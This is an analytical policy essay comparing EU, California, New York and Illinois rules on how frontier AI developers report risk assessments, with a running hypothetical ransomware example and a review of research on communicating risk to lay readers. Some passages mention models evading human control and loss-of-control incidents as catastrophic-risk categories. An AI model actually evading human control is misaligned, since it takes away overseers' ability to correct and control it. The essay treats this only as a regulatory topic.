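The developer could choose any of the four rows. Anthropic's "low" and "very low" would probably count as scores in words. A regulator would find it hard to reject this form of answer, because the Code gives it as an example. A strict regulator might still object that the Code also requires "state-of-the-art" estimation methods, and that an adjective alone no longer qualifies once better methods exist.

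The Code is stricter about thresholds. For each of the main systemic risks, companies must define their own tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the next step as comparing the risk estimates with these tiers. That is hard to do if the estimate is an adjective and the tier is a score on a capability test.

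The Code also requires a safety margin, so the ransomware developer couldn't just compare its central estimate of 130 with the limit of 150. It would have to allow for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. But the margin only has to be "appropriate", so the developer would meet the limit if it allowed for 10 extra losses but exceed it if it allowed for 50.

### When the EU public gets a summary

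Signatories must publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The test is whether publication helps to manage the risk, so a reader's good reason for wanting the information, such as a shop owner deciding whether to buy better backups, is not enough on its own.

The rule on publication also doesn't specify who decides when a summary is necessary, so the company decides first. It could argue that the AI Office already has the full report and that publication adds nothing. The AI Office could reply that outside researchers find mistakes that a company and its chosen evaluators miss, and that signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. The AI Office's argument seems stronger, at least for a new and very capable model, but the wording allows either reading.

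A company also doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Published summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the company's safeguards, but they must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and of the safeguards. The Code doesn't set a length, a reading level or a scale for these summaries.

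In the Code, Samwald and colleagues list interviews and surveys of lay people among the ways to gather evidence about a risk. They also recommend involving lay representatives of civil society in understanding a model's effects. So a company might ask the shop owner about ransomware during its assessment without ever giving her a result she can read.

### California and New York

The American laws begin with a duty to publish. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

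A large developer must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Seven items in the report are simple facts, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. The developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

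Californians therefore get an account of the results with every new model, whether or not the developer thinks publication is necessary. But SB 53 doesn't set a length or level of detail for the summary, and a system card that includes the information is enough. The developer must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously", but the reporting rules don't specify where in the report the summary should go. In a document as long as the Opus 5 card, its position affects whether a non-expert finds it.

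The summary required by SB 53 doesn't have to contain a probability. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This definition gives figures for the size of the harm, but uses only the word "material" for how likely it must be.

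The definition also limits the causes of harm. It covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and models that evade human control. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Criminals who use a model to write ransomware are directing it themselves, so the losses in the example would probably fall outside SB 53 even if they reached billions of dollars.

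A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company, normally every three months. The public can't obtain this summary, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law. The reporting rules don't require the developer to send the office the full assessment behind a published summary, so an official who wants to check the claims in a system card may have to start from the published text, like everyone else.

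Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. This ban is the closest SB 53 comes to regulating how developers word their results. It would prohibit inventing a test score, but probably not honestly describing a risk as "low" without defining the term.

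The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows SB 53 closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March. The two laws require the same transparency reports, but their wording on safety frameworks differs slightly. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and California doesn't include that phrase. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes both the reports and the frameworks as identical.

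In New York, the confidential summaries on internal use go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that this office may also adopt regulations to implement the Act, and Alston & Bird say the department is charged with setting transparency standards. New York could therefore probably introduce a fixed report format without another vote in the legislature.

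In their opening findings, both legislatures call for reporting that is "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The sections that follow make reporting mandatory, but for risk results they standardise only the list of topics.

Some of this may change as officials put the laws into practice. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say California has to decide at the start of implementation how detailed safety frameworks should be. They describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check the companies' claims.

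### Illinois and the machine-readable summary

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and requires nearly the same transparency report. It also requires developers to provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", a rule that the reporting provisions in California and New York lack.

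A machine-readable file is one that software can process without a person retyping it. Such files would help researchers collect results from every developer and track them over time. But the Act doesn't define "machine-readable" or list the fields the file should contain. One developer's file could hold the entry "cyber risk: low" and another's a full probability distribution. A program could load both and still be unable to tell which risk was greater. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel doesn't solve this problem either.

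Illinois also lets developers publish the required information inside a system card. This permission covers the paragraphs that list the contents, but seemingly not the separate paragraph on machine-readable summaries. If so, developers will need to produce those summaries in addition to the usual long PDF.

The other addition is an independent audit every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement, with no equivalent in California or New York. The auditor sees unredacted material, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and can't be paid a fee that depends on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

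The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following its own safety framework. This would help readers, who currently have to take most companies' word for it. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable or whether readers can understand the published summary. If the ransomware developer had set its limit at 1,000 losses instead of 150 and kept to it, an auditor could still find that the developer had complied.

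Illinois's emergency management agency receives the summaries on internal use. The state exempts these summaries, unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests.

### Comparing the four regimes

| | EU Code, for signatories | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
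| Risk results | Probability and severity of each systemic risk, test results, reasons for accepting the risk | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | As in California | As in California, plus a compliance audit |
| Sent to the regulator | Full Model Report | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use; redacted audit report |
| Shown to the public | Summary, only if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Summary with each new model | Summary with each new model | Summary with each new model; audit summary and redacted report |
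| Redactions | For the AI Office, only under national security law; for the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As in California | As in California |
| Format of risk results | Any adequate format | None set | None in the Act; the state office can make rules | Machine-readable, with no set fields |
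| Common scale or plain-language rule for risk results | None | None | None | None |

Only the EU Code requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. A developer in California can summarise an assessment of whether a model crossed a capability threshold, with no estimate of probability. This suits current practice, since most developers' results take that form, but the public summary in the United States can therefore omit the likelihood of harm, which is the figure the shop owner most needs.

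In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A document can comply even if a non-expert can't follow it, so the fines give developers no reason to rewrite it.

### Reports that do have a fixed form

American and European officials have prescribed forms for other AI documents. New York and Illinois require large developers to file a statement of who owns them, in the form the responsible agency prescribes. Under all three American laws, a report on a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

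That phrase is the closest any of the three states comes to a plain-language rule for safety information, and it applies to a report that the public can't request. The states will publish yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. They don't have to include the plain statements in these reports.

The EU has gone further by setting a standard form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories of the Code's separate transparency chapter must keep their documentation in a Model Documentation Form, which has fields for licensing, technical specifications, uses and datasets. The European Commission calls the form "user-friendly", meaning easy for the companies that fill it in.

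The form does not cover risk results. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* covers the documents that the Act requires for all general-purpose models, and leaves the extra documents for models with systemic risk to the safety chapter. That chapter requires signatories to have a detailed description of their tests, results and safeguards ready for the AI Office, but provides no form for it. Two companies would therefore list their models' licences in the same format, but each could choose how to describe its models' dangers.

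The second form, meant for outside readers, is a public summary of the content used to train a model, which the AI Act requires providers to publish. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) refers to a template for this summary that the AI Office would provide, and the Commission published one in July 2025. The Act's recitals say that the template should be simple and allow a narrative summary, and that copyright holders are among the people the summary should help. The EU was thus willing to require a public document for readers with a clear use for it, and small firms deciding how to protect themselves from ransomware also have a clear use for the results of a risk assessment.

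The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, makes a similar division within one law. It lets the Commission set templates for transparency reports, in which platforms count things like complaints and decisions to remove content. The Commission adopted these templates in November 2024. The largest platforms must also assess the systemic risks of their services, for example to elections, and publish the results. The Act sets no template for these risk assessment reports and doesn't give the Commission the same power to create one. It is easier to agree on how to count removed posts than on how to measure a risk to an election or a risk from AI.

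Developers can use METR's (2025) unofficial example safety framework, which is based on the Code, as a starting point for the EU. It is in the public domain and includes a section on the contents of model reports. If several companies copied it, their documents could become more alike, but no company has to use it.

### Proposals from late 2026

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to a summary by the UK's Society for Computers and Law, the committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them. The committee's list of ten weaknesses in UK safeguards begins with the lack of definitions for unacceptable harms and risk thresholds.

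The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept. AISI would provide technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of high-risk systems would have to back up their safety claims and let independent evaluators examine them. In the ransomware example, ministers answerable to Parliament would set the figure of 150 for every developer. Using the same figure would remove one of the main obstacles to comparing results.

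The committee also says that firms, the public and Parliament are entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. This recognises lay readers more directly than the American laws do. But SCL's summary doesn't mention a report format or a version for lay readers, and knowing who set a limit is little use to people who can't tell how close a model comes to it.

The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a US federal bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would require developers to test their models, share the findings with the public and allow routine reviews by independent evaluators. The government could block a release that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The state laws use the same figures, but not as grounds for blocking a release. The article does not specify what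 form the public findings would take or whether non-experts should be able to follow them.

A federal law could also weaken the Illinois rule on machine-readable summaries. Illinois must designate federal laws whose rules on incident reporting and audits are at least substantially equivalent to its own, and a developer that follows one of them can count as complying with the Illinois Act. A federal law doesn't have to require machine-readable summaries to be designated, so a developer might be able to drop them by following the federal law instead.

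IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the UK prime minister wants countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027. One of its four safeguards would require developers to be transparent about risks and report incidents. AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. The article doesn't mention a reporting format or lay readers. International standards would be a sensible place to set the units for risk results, which ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 leaves open.

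## Why regulators have not required a common, readable format

The European Commission has written a form for describing a model's licence and a template for summarising its training data, so officials can prescribe a document when they want to. Why haven't they done so for risk results? There are seven explanations worth taking seriously. Officials gave some of them, and commentators inferred the rest. They are hard to weigh because people use the word "transparency" for three separate demands:

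- publication: anyone can obtain the result
- a common format: every developer fills in the same fields, in the same units
- plain language: a non-expert reader can find the result, restate it and use it

The ransomware developer could meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two. It could publish a 200-page system card that uses its own scale. It could send the regulator a standard form that nobody else sees. Or it could explain the risk clearly on one page, using its own scale, and give the page only to its customers. A good reason for refusing one demand may not be a reason for refusing the others.

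### Reports are written for a regulator

The EU's rules give regulators little reason to require a readable format. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office gets the full Model Report, and the public gets a summary only where publication helps to manage the risk. The AI Office employs or can hire specialists, who would learn nothing new from a plain-language version, and writing one would take the developer some effort.

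Specialists need a common format as much as anyone, because they have to compare companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers stop a release when a model reaches a capability threshold, while others add more safeguards. Developers also often leave out a safety margin. As a result, regulators, security professionals and end users struggle to understand the risks and the developers' decisions.

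California chose differently, and its reasoning is usually summed up as "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The study produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report does not argue for any particular bill, but its principles help explain SB 53's approach.

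The "trust" part means that policy should draw on developers' expertise, because they know more about their models than anyone else. The "verify" part comes from industries that misused the same advantage. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to check what developers claim. They think policy should often put public disclosure first, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have limited resources. They add that disclosure isn't enough without independent evaluators, whistleblower protection and an incident reporting system.

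This argument supports publication, but it neither requires nor rules out the other two demands. Many of the journalists and academics who would do the checking can cope with a technical document. Still, Bommasani and colleagues want disclosures to be "legible" as well as available, and want policymakers to develop clear standards for them. SB 53 requires publication but leaves legibility mostly to the developers. That order made some sense, because nobody can standardise information that companies haven't released. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about safeguards.

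This explanation accounts for the EU's lack of a plain-language rule but not its lack of a common format, and it hardly applies to California.

### The measures are too immature

The technical evidence here is strong. Ziosi and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt's wording can change a test result, and that testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have. Test scores also don't measure risk by themselves, which is why the developer assessing ransomware risk had to add a guess about the number of criminals.

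Developers who have a decent estimate still have little guidance on how to present it beyond the EU Code's examples. Ziosi and colleagues say there is no specific guidance on keeping an estimate understandable and useful for decisions while still showing its uncertainty and the different ways the harm could come about. They worry that a simple score would lead people to treat the question as settled too early. Suppose that 20 of the 30 extra ransomware losses came from more convincing scam emails and 10 from better malicious code. That breakdown would give the shop owner a reason to train her staff to recognise the emails, which a rating of "moderate" would not.

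One of the broadest surveys of unsolved problems in AI risk management covers presentation only in passing, because it excludes communication, consultation, recording and reporting to keep its scope manageable. A later version may include these topics.

Their classification of the problems weakens the case for waiting. They sort each problem into one of three types: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to carry out what people already agree on. They put the presentation of risk estimates in the second type and the lack of comparable acceptance criteria, the rules for deciding which risks to accept, in the third. If they are right, developers could make their criteria easier to compare now, without a scientific breakthrough. Comparable estimates may have to wait, since several of the underlying measurement problems come from a lack of scientific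 consensus.

The science is also further along for some risks than for others. Researchers have built nine quantitative models of cyber risk. These start from a baseline without AI, break an attack into steps and combine estimates for each step, much like the ransomware calculation. There is no relevant historical data on loss of control, and discrimination is hard to express as an estimate of any kind. A form could require numbers for cyber risk and let developers write "not estimated" for loss of control if they give a reason.

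Two further objections concern safety cases. Engineers designed them for mature systems, and Ziosi and colleagues note that safety cases become less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case also cannot rule out risks nobody has thought of.

Ryan Greenblatt of the non-profit Redwood Research made the other objection in January 2025, in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*. He argued that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies probably won't manage to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, and probably won't stop on their own when they fail. If so, a form that accepted only "safe enough" as an answer would tempt companies to overstate their case. Letting them report a high or unknown risk would make their reports more honest, and arguably more useful to a legislator.

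One possible reason is that the science is immature. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute have said so in discussing safety cases, and California's advisers wrote that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. Both were describing the state of the field, so it is an inference that this explains the missing format. Immature science is a good reason not to demand a single number for every risk, but a poor reason to let each developer choose which facts to include, because readers most need to see the interval and the assumptions when results are uncertain.

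### Publication would reveal dangerous details or trade secrets

Some of what developers know would help criminals. A full account of the attack simulations in the ransomware example would contain working attacks, and a full account of the safeguard tests would show which requests got through. Developers also don't want competitors to read how they build and test their models. Lawmakers accept both concerns, since all three American state laws allow redactions for security and trade secrets.

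Bommasani and colleagues reply that whether disclosure is safe depends on how detailed it is. Developers can safely publish general descriptions of a risk, especially one already seen in other models. They should report a specific weakness to the companies that can fix it before publishing it. Publishing what competitors already know does developers little harm, and they can send sensitive commercial information to the government in confidence, provided that the government can keep it secure. Bommasani and colleagues also "strongly believe" that the industry is so immature that companies could be more open with little or no harm to security or competition, but they don't measure that harm.

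The ransomware result suggests that they are right at least about headline figures. "130 losses per 100,000 firms, 90% interval 105 to 180, limit 150" gives the shop owner the result they need but gives an attacker, who wants the method, almost nothing to work with. There will be exceptions. For example, attackers could learn where to look from a finding that a model can break one particular kind of industrial control system. The need for secrecy therefore justifies withholding some details, and occasionally a result, but it has no bearing on the format or wording of what the developer does publish.

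### The White House framework

The Trump administration has withheld more than test details. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office says the order directs the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing what the models can do in cyberattacks. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold for a model to be covered is also classified. The order does not classify the voluntary framework, which is supposed to set out how companies and the government work together.

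Officials nevertheless decided not to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that they told a handful of technology companies about the decision in August, and that the White House didn't respond when asked for its reasons. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act that month and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), it objects that the executive branch set up the process without legislation and is now choosing which companies can release their products, with no outside oversight.

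The Office of the National Cyber Director gave the official reasons on 30 October, when it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index.

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for government deliberations and legal advice |
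| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 | Privilege |
| 28 messages naming "trusted partners" with early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed. Of those grounds, only national security and the cybersecurity law relate to what an attacker might learn from the framework. Privilege protects officials' policy discussions and the advice they receive, so the government could also claim it for a harmless document. That claim seems weak for the framework itself, because officials had finished it and previewed it to companies.

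The decision drew criticism from people who disagree about how much regulation AI needs. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, objects that the preview largely left out open-source developers, which favours the big companies. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right signed a letter asking for publication.

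*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, in Homeland Security Newswire, makes a narrower argument that is harder to answer. It accepts that officials may need to hide details that would help someone carry out an attack, but argues that they could restrict only those details and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging one. California's advisers made the same distinction between levels of detail a year earlier.

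A columnist at Semafor partly defends the administration. He agrees that nobody would trust secret safety tests for drugs or cars. But he thinks there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody can certify an AI model as safe, and the real purpose of the government's reviews is to give it early notice of new capabilities. He also thinks some of what it learns is worth keeping private for cyber defence and offence. If he is right about the purpose, the public shouldn't treat a government review as a safety approval. Readers could judge this more easily if they could see the review criteria.

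CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the outcome of a review, or even reveal that one took place. Senator Budd's office also cites reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government, had been told to stop publishing its findings. If so, the public would lose an independent source for checking a developer's system card.

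The stated national security concerns may explain why the classified tests stay secret, but not why the government couldn't publish a redacted version of the framework. They also aren't a reason against requiring developers to report their own results in a common format.

### A fixed form would freeze changing practice

If a legislature had designed a form in early 2025, it would probably have stopped matching how companies assessed risk within a year or so. The legislature might well have built it around Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which the company modelled loosely on the US government's safety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. By February 2026, Anthropic had moved away from fixed levels. A form based on OpenAI's first framework would have had a box for persuasion, which OpenAI stopped tracking in April 2025.

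Formal standards also change slowly. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the safety frameworks of five developers with international risk management standards. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and the International Electrotechnical Commission reviews its own every three to twelve. Developers' frameworks adapt much faster and address dangers specific to frontier AI, but they often don't state what the company means by risk, why a threshold is where it is, or how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. The standards have a settled vocabulary for these matters, but they are abstract and were not written for frontier AI.

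The researchers recommend a future standard that would keep developers' specific tests and thresholds, connect each threshold to severity and likelihood, and commit companies to disclosing risk assessment results outside the company, with clear rules for redaction. Aviation regulators, for example, use a threshold tied to likelihood. They accept less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI developers' thresholds, by contrast, mostly describe scenarios in words.

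Test methods change every few months, but readers will still want to know the harm, the baseline, the likelihood, the uncertainty and the limit. A form could fix those fields without freezing the methods, and an agency could revise it without new legislation. Bommasani and colleagues point to building codes, which cap the height of a stair in California at 7.5 inches and still change as engineering improves. They acknowledge that AI changes much faster than the older technologies they discuss.

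They also warn that early choices tend to stick, citing the internet's weak early security. A bad form would be hard to get rid of, but so is the habit of letting every developer report in its own way, and each new system card adds to a record that later readers can't compare. Commentators inferred this explanation from the fact that standards change slowly while AI practice changes quickly. It is a strong reason to keep detailed tests and company-specific levels out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to reject a short form that an agency can update.

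### Regulators lack staff and time

Creating a common format means choosing the fields, consulting companies, testing drafts and answering questions about edge cases. The European Commission took about two years to adopt the Digital Services Act's templates, which cover only counts of things like removed posts. Ziosi and colleagues note that only a handful of well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations of frontier models, so a regulator that wants to build this expertise has few places to recruit from.

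But a shortage of staff is also a reason to want a common format. An official who has to read six reports will finish sooner if the risk estimate is in the same place in each. Bommasani and colleagues think governments can also reduce the cost to companies with a well-designed reporting interface and fewer duplicate requests. Officials can write quickly when a subject has political priority. The White House framework, for example, is dated less than two months after the executive order. This doesn't show that the framework is good, but a short form for risk results would not obviously take longer to write than its seven pages.

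This explanation is mostly inference. Limited staff and time could explain a delay in setting a format, but not why the law doesn't instruct New York's new office, which can make rules, to write a risk form.

### Developers lobbied for flexibility

Developers have a motive to resist a common format, because a company that chooses its own scale can choose one that flatters its results, and customers can't easily rank it against competitors. Developers also have access to rule-makers. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the White House reportedly circulated its draft framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits. This is evidence that the companies had a chance to influence the framework, but not that they asked for flexibility, let alone that they opposed a reporting format in California or Brussels.

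Tobacco regulation provides better evidence that companies lobby over how risk is presented. The first US rule, in 1966, required cigarette packs to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues recount that the companies lobbied for this line in place of a stronger warning, and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. The warning was public, identical on every brand and easy to read, but it left out most of what the companies knew. Lobbying can therefore lead to a weak common format as well as to none, which is a risk if AI developers start to support a common format.

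Some AI developers now appear to support common reporting rules. OpenAI has called for shared definitions of high-quality evidence, and Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would require developers to share test findings with the public. Large companies may favor such rules because they match what the companies already do and burden smaller rivals, but that is a different theory from the one that they lobbied for flexibility. Requests for flexibility may also come from engineers who sincerely think the measures are immature. Lobbying probably had some effect, but the claim that it caused the lack of a common format is an inference from thin evidence.

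### US free-speech law limits compelled statements

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Bommasani and colleagues raise this as a constraint on disclosure laws. They say a mandate is more likely to survive in court if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" rather than "highly subjective", and if providing it isn't unduly burdensome.

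Reporting requirements can be challenged under the First Amendment, as happened in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. A California law required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these reporting rules probably violated the First Amendment because they made a company describe its policies on contested subjects in terms the state had chosen. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the rules.

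*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided a few weeks earlier, involved a requirement closer to AI risk reporting. California had required online businesses to write reports on whether their services could expose children to harmful material. The court upheld an order blocking the requirement, partly because it made businesses give an opinion on a risk.

Neither case was about AI, but at the end of 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI argued that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets, so at least one AI developer is prepared to use this argument against disclosure rules.

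The legal risk of a common format for risk results would depend on what developers had to report. Release dates, test scores and lists of safeguards are facts. An estimate such as "130 losses a year" involves judgement, but a developer can state the figures and assumptions behind it. A rule that made the developer call its own model a "severe danger to the public", on a scale written by the state, would be much easier to challenge in court. California could argue that ransomware losses are a question of product safety, not a political controversy like hate speech. A court might agree, but a cautious drafter would still prefer factual fields to a mandatory grade.

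Free-speech law can't be the whole explanation for the missing format, because the EU isn't bound by the First Amendment and hasn't set one either. California also passed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so fear of a lawsuit didn't stop it from compelling some speech about risk. The state's advisers stated the free-speech constraint, but the claim that it kept lawmakers from setting a format is an inference.

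### Which demand each explanation counts against

| Explanation | Who gave it | Against publication? | Against a common format? | Against plain language? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for a regulator | Built into the EU Code | Yes, in the EU | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Immature measures | Government researchers and advisers, about the science; inferred as the reason | Hardly | Against one number for every risk | Against simple scores that hide uncertainty |
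| Dangerous details and trade secrets | Officials and lawmakers | Against some details | No | No |
| Freezing practice | Inferred | No | Against fixed methods and levels | No |
| Staff and time | Inferred | No | Could delay it | Could delay it |
| Lobbying | Inferred | A possible cause, not a reason | A possible cause, not a reason | A possible cause, not a reason |
| Free speech | California's advisers, as a constraint; inferred as the reason | Against opinions | Against grades written by the state | Against scripted warnings that go beyond facts |

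The dispute over the White House framework is almost entirely about publication. Even if its critics won in court and obtained all seven pages, developers would still report their results on different scales.

Plain language faces the weakest objections of the three. A developer that has already published an estimate and its interval reveals no secrets by restating them in an ordinary sentence. Restating them doesn't commit developers to a particular test method, and the sentence can still include the uncertainty.

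The remaining possibility is that hardly anyone with influence has asked for a plain-language rule. The groups that wrote to the White House wanted to see how the review process works. Ziosi and colleagues set communication aside, and the AI Safety Index doesn't grade companies on it. Many organised groups lobby legislators, but small firms worried about ransomware are not yet asking for readable AI risk reports.

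## How non-experts understand risk figures, scales and arguments

If small firms did start asking for readable reports, developers would have to word the results carefully, because readers draw different conclusions from different versions of the same true statement. Psychologists have tested some of these versions on thousands of people, using questions about climate, health and official statistics rather than AI.

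### The ransomware estimate in five forms

In the hypothetical region, 100 of the 100,000 small firms suffer a ransomware loss in an ordinary year, and the developer expects 130 after it releases its model. The developer could report this increase in at least five ways.

| Form | The result in that form | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | "Losses rise by 30%" | The model makes a noticeable difference | Whether losses rise from 100 to 130 or from 10 to 13 |
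| Absolute increase | "3 extra losses a year per 10,000 firms" | One firm's added risk is small | The existing 10 losses per 10,000 |
| Label | "Moderate" | The developer sees some cause for concern | The harm, the units, the baseline and the limit |
| Matrix cell | "Likely × low impact" | Likelihood and severity are separate | What counts as "likely" or "low" |
| Interval and limit | "130 losses, 90% interval 105 to 180, limit 150" | The total may exceed the limit | How likely it is to do so |

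The first two rows are equally accurate, but "30%" sounds alarming and "3 in 10,000" sounds like almost nothing, so a writer with an interest in the outcome can pick whichever helps their case. The shop owner needs the two totals, 10 in 10,000 before the release and 13 in 10,000 after it. She can work out either figure from those.

The last row is the most informative, but a hurried reader could read it as either "passed" or "failed". If the upper half of the estimate follows a bell curve, the chance of more than 150 losses is about one in four. The developer has the full curve and could print that figure.

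### Counting people instead of giving percentages

The best-known experiments on number formats concern a particular kind of problem, which is working out what a positive test result means. Suppose that 1% of women who attend breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? The answer comes from Bayes' theorem:

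(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

The same problem can be stated in counts of women. Of every 1,000 who attend, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Another 95 of the 990 without cancer also test positive. That makes 103 positive tests, of which 8 are correct. The answer is still 7.8%, but the reader only has to divide 8 by 103. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

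Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, gave 15 such problems to 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. Each student attempted every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with frequencies. An answer counted only if it was exactly right after rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method. With the standard wording, students solved 16% of the problems with probabilities and 46% with frequencies. A shorter wording with fewer figures raised these rates to 28% and 50%.

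In a second study, 15 students at the University of Konstanz saw either the probability for one person or a percentage of a group, such as "1% of women". The percentages didn't help, as students gave 60 correct answers out of 540 with percentages and 66 out of 540 with probabilities. The benefit therefore seems to depend on actual counts that the reader can add and divide.

Later work also found that frequencies help, but suggests the benefit is smaller. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians succeeded 46% of the time with frequencies and did better with them on all four diagnostic tasks. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found average success rates of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The relative improvement is large, but about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong with frequencies. Psychologists disagree about why counts help.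 Some credit the counts themselves, while others think the benefit comes from making clear which group the numbers describe.

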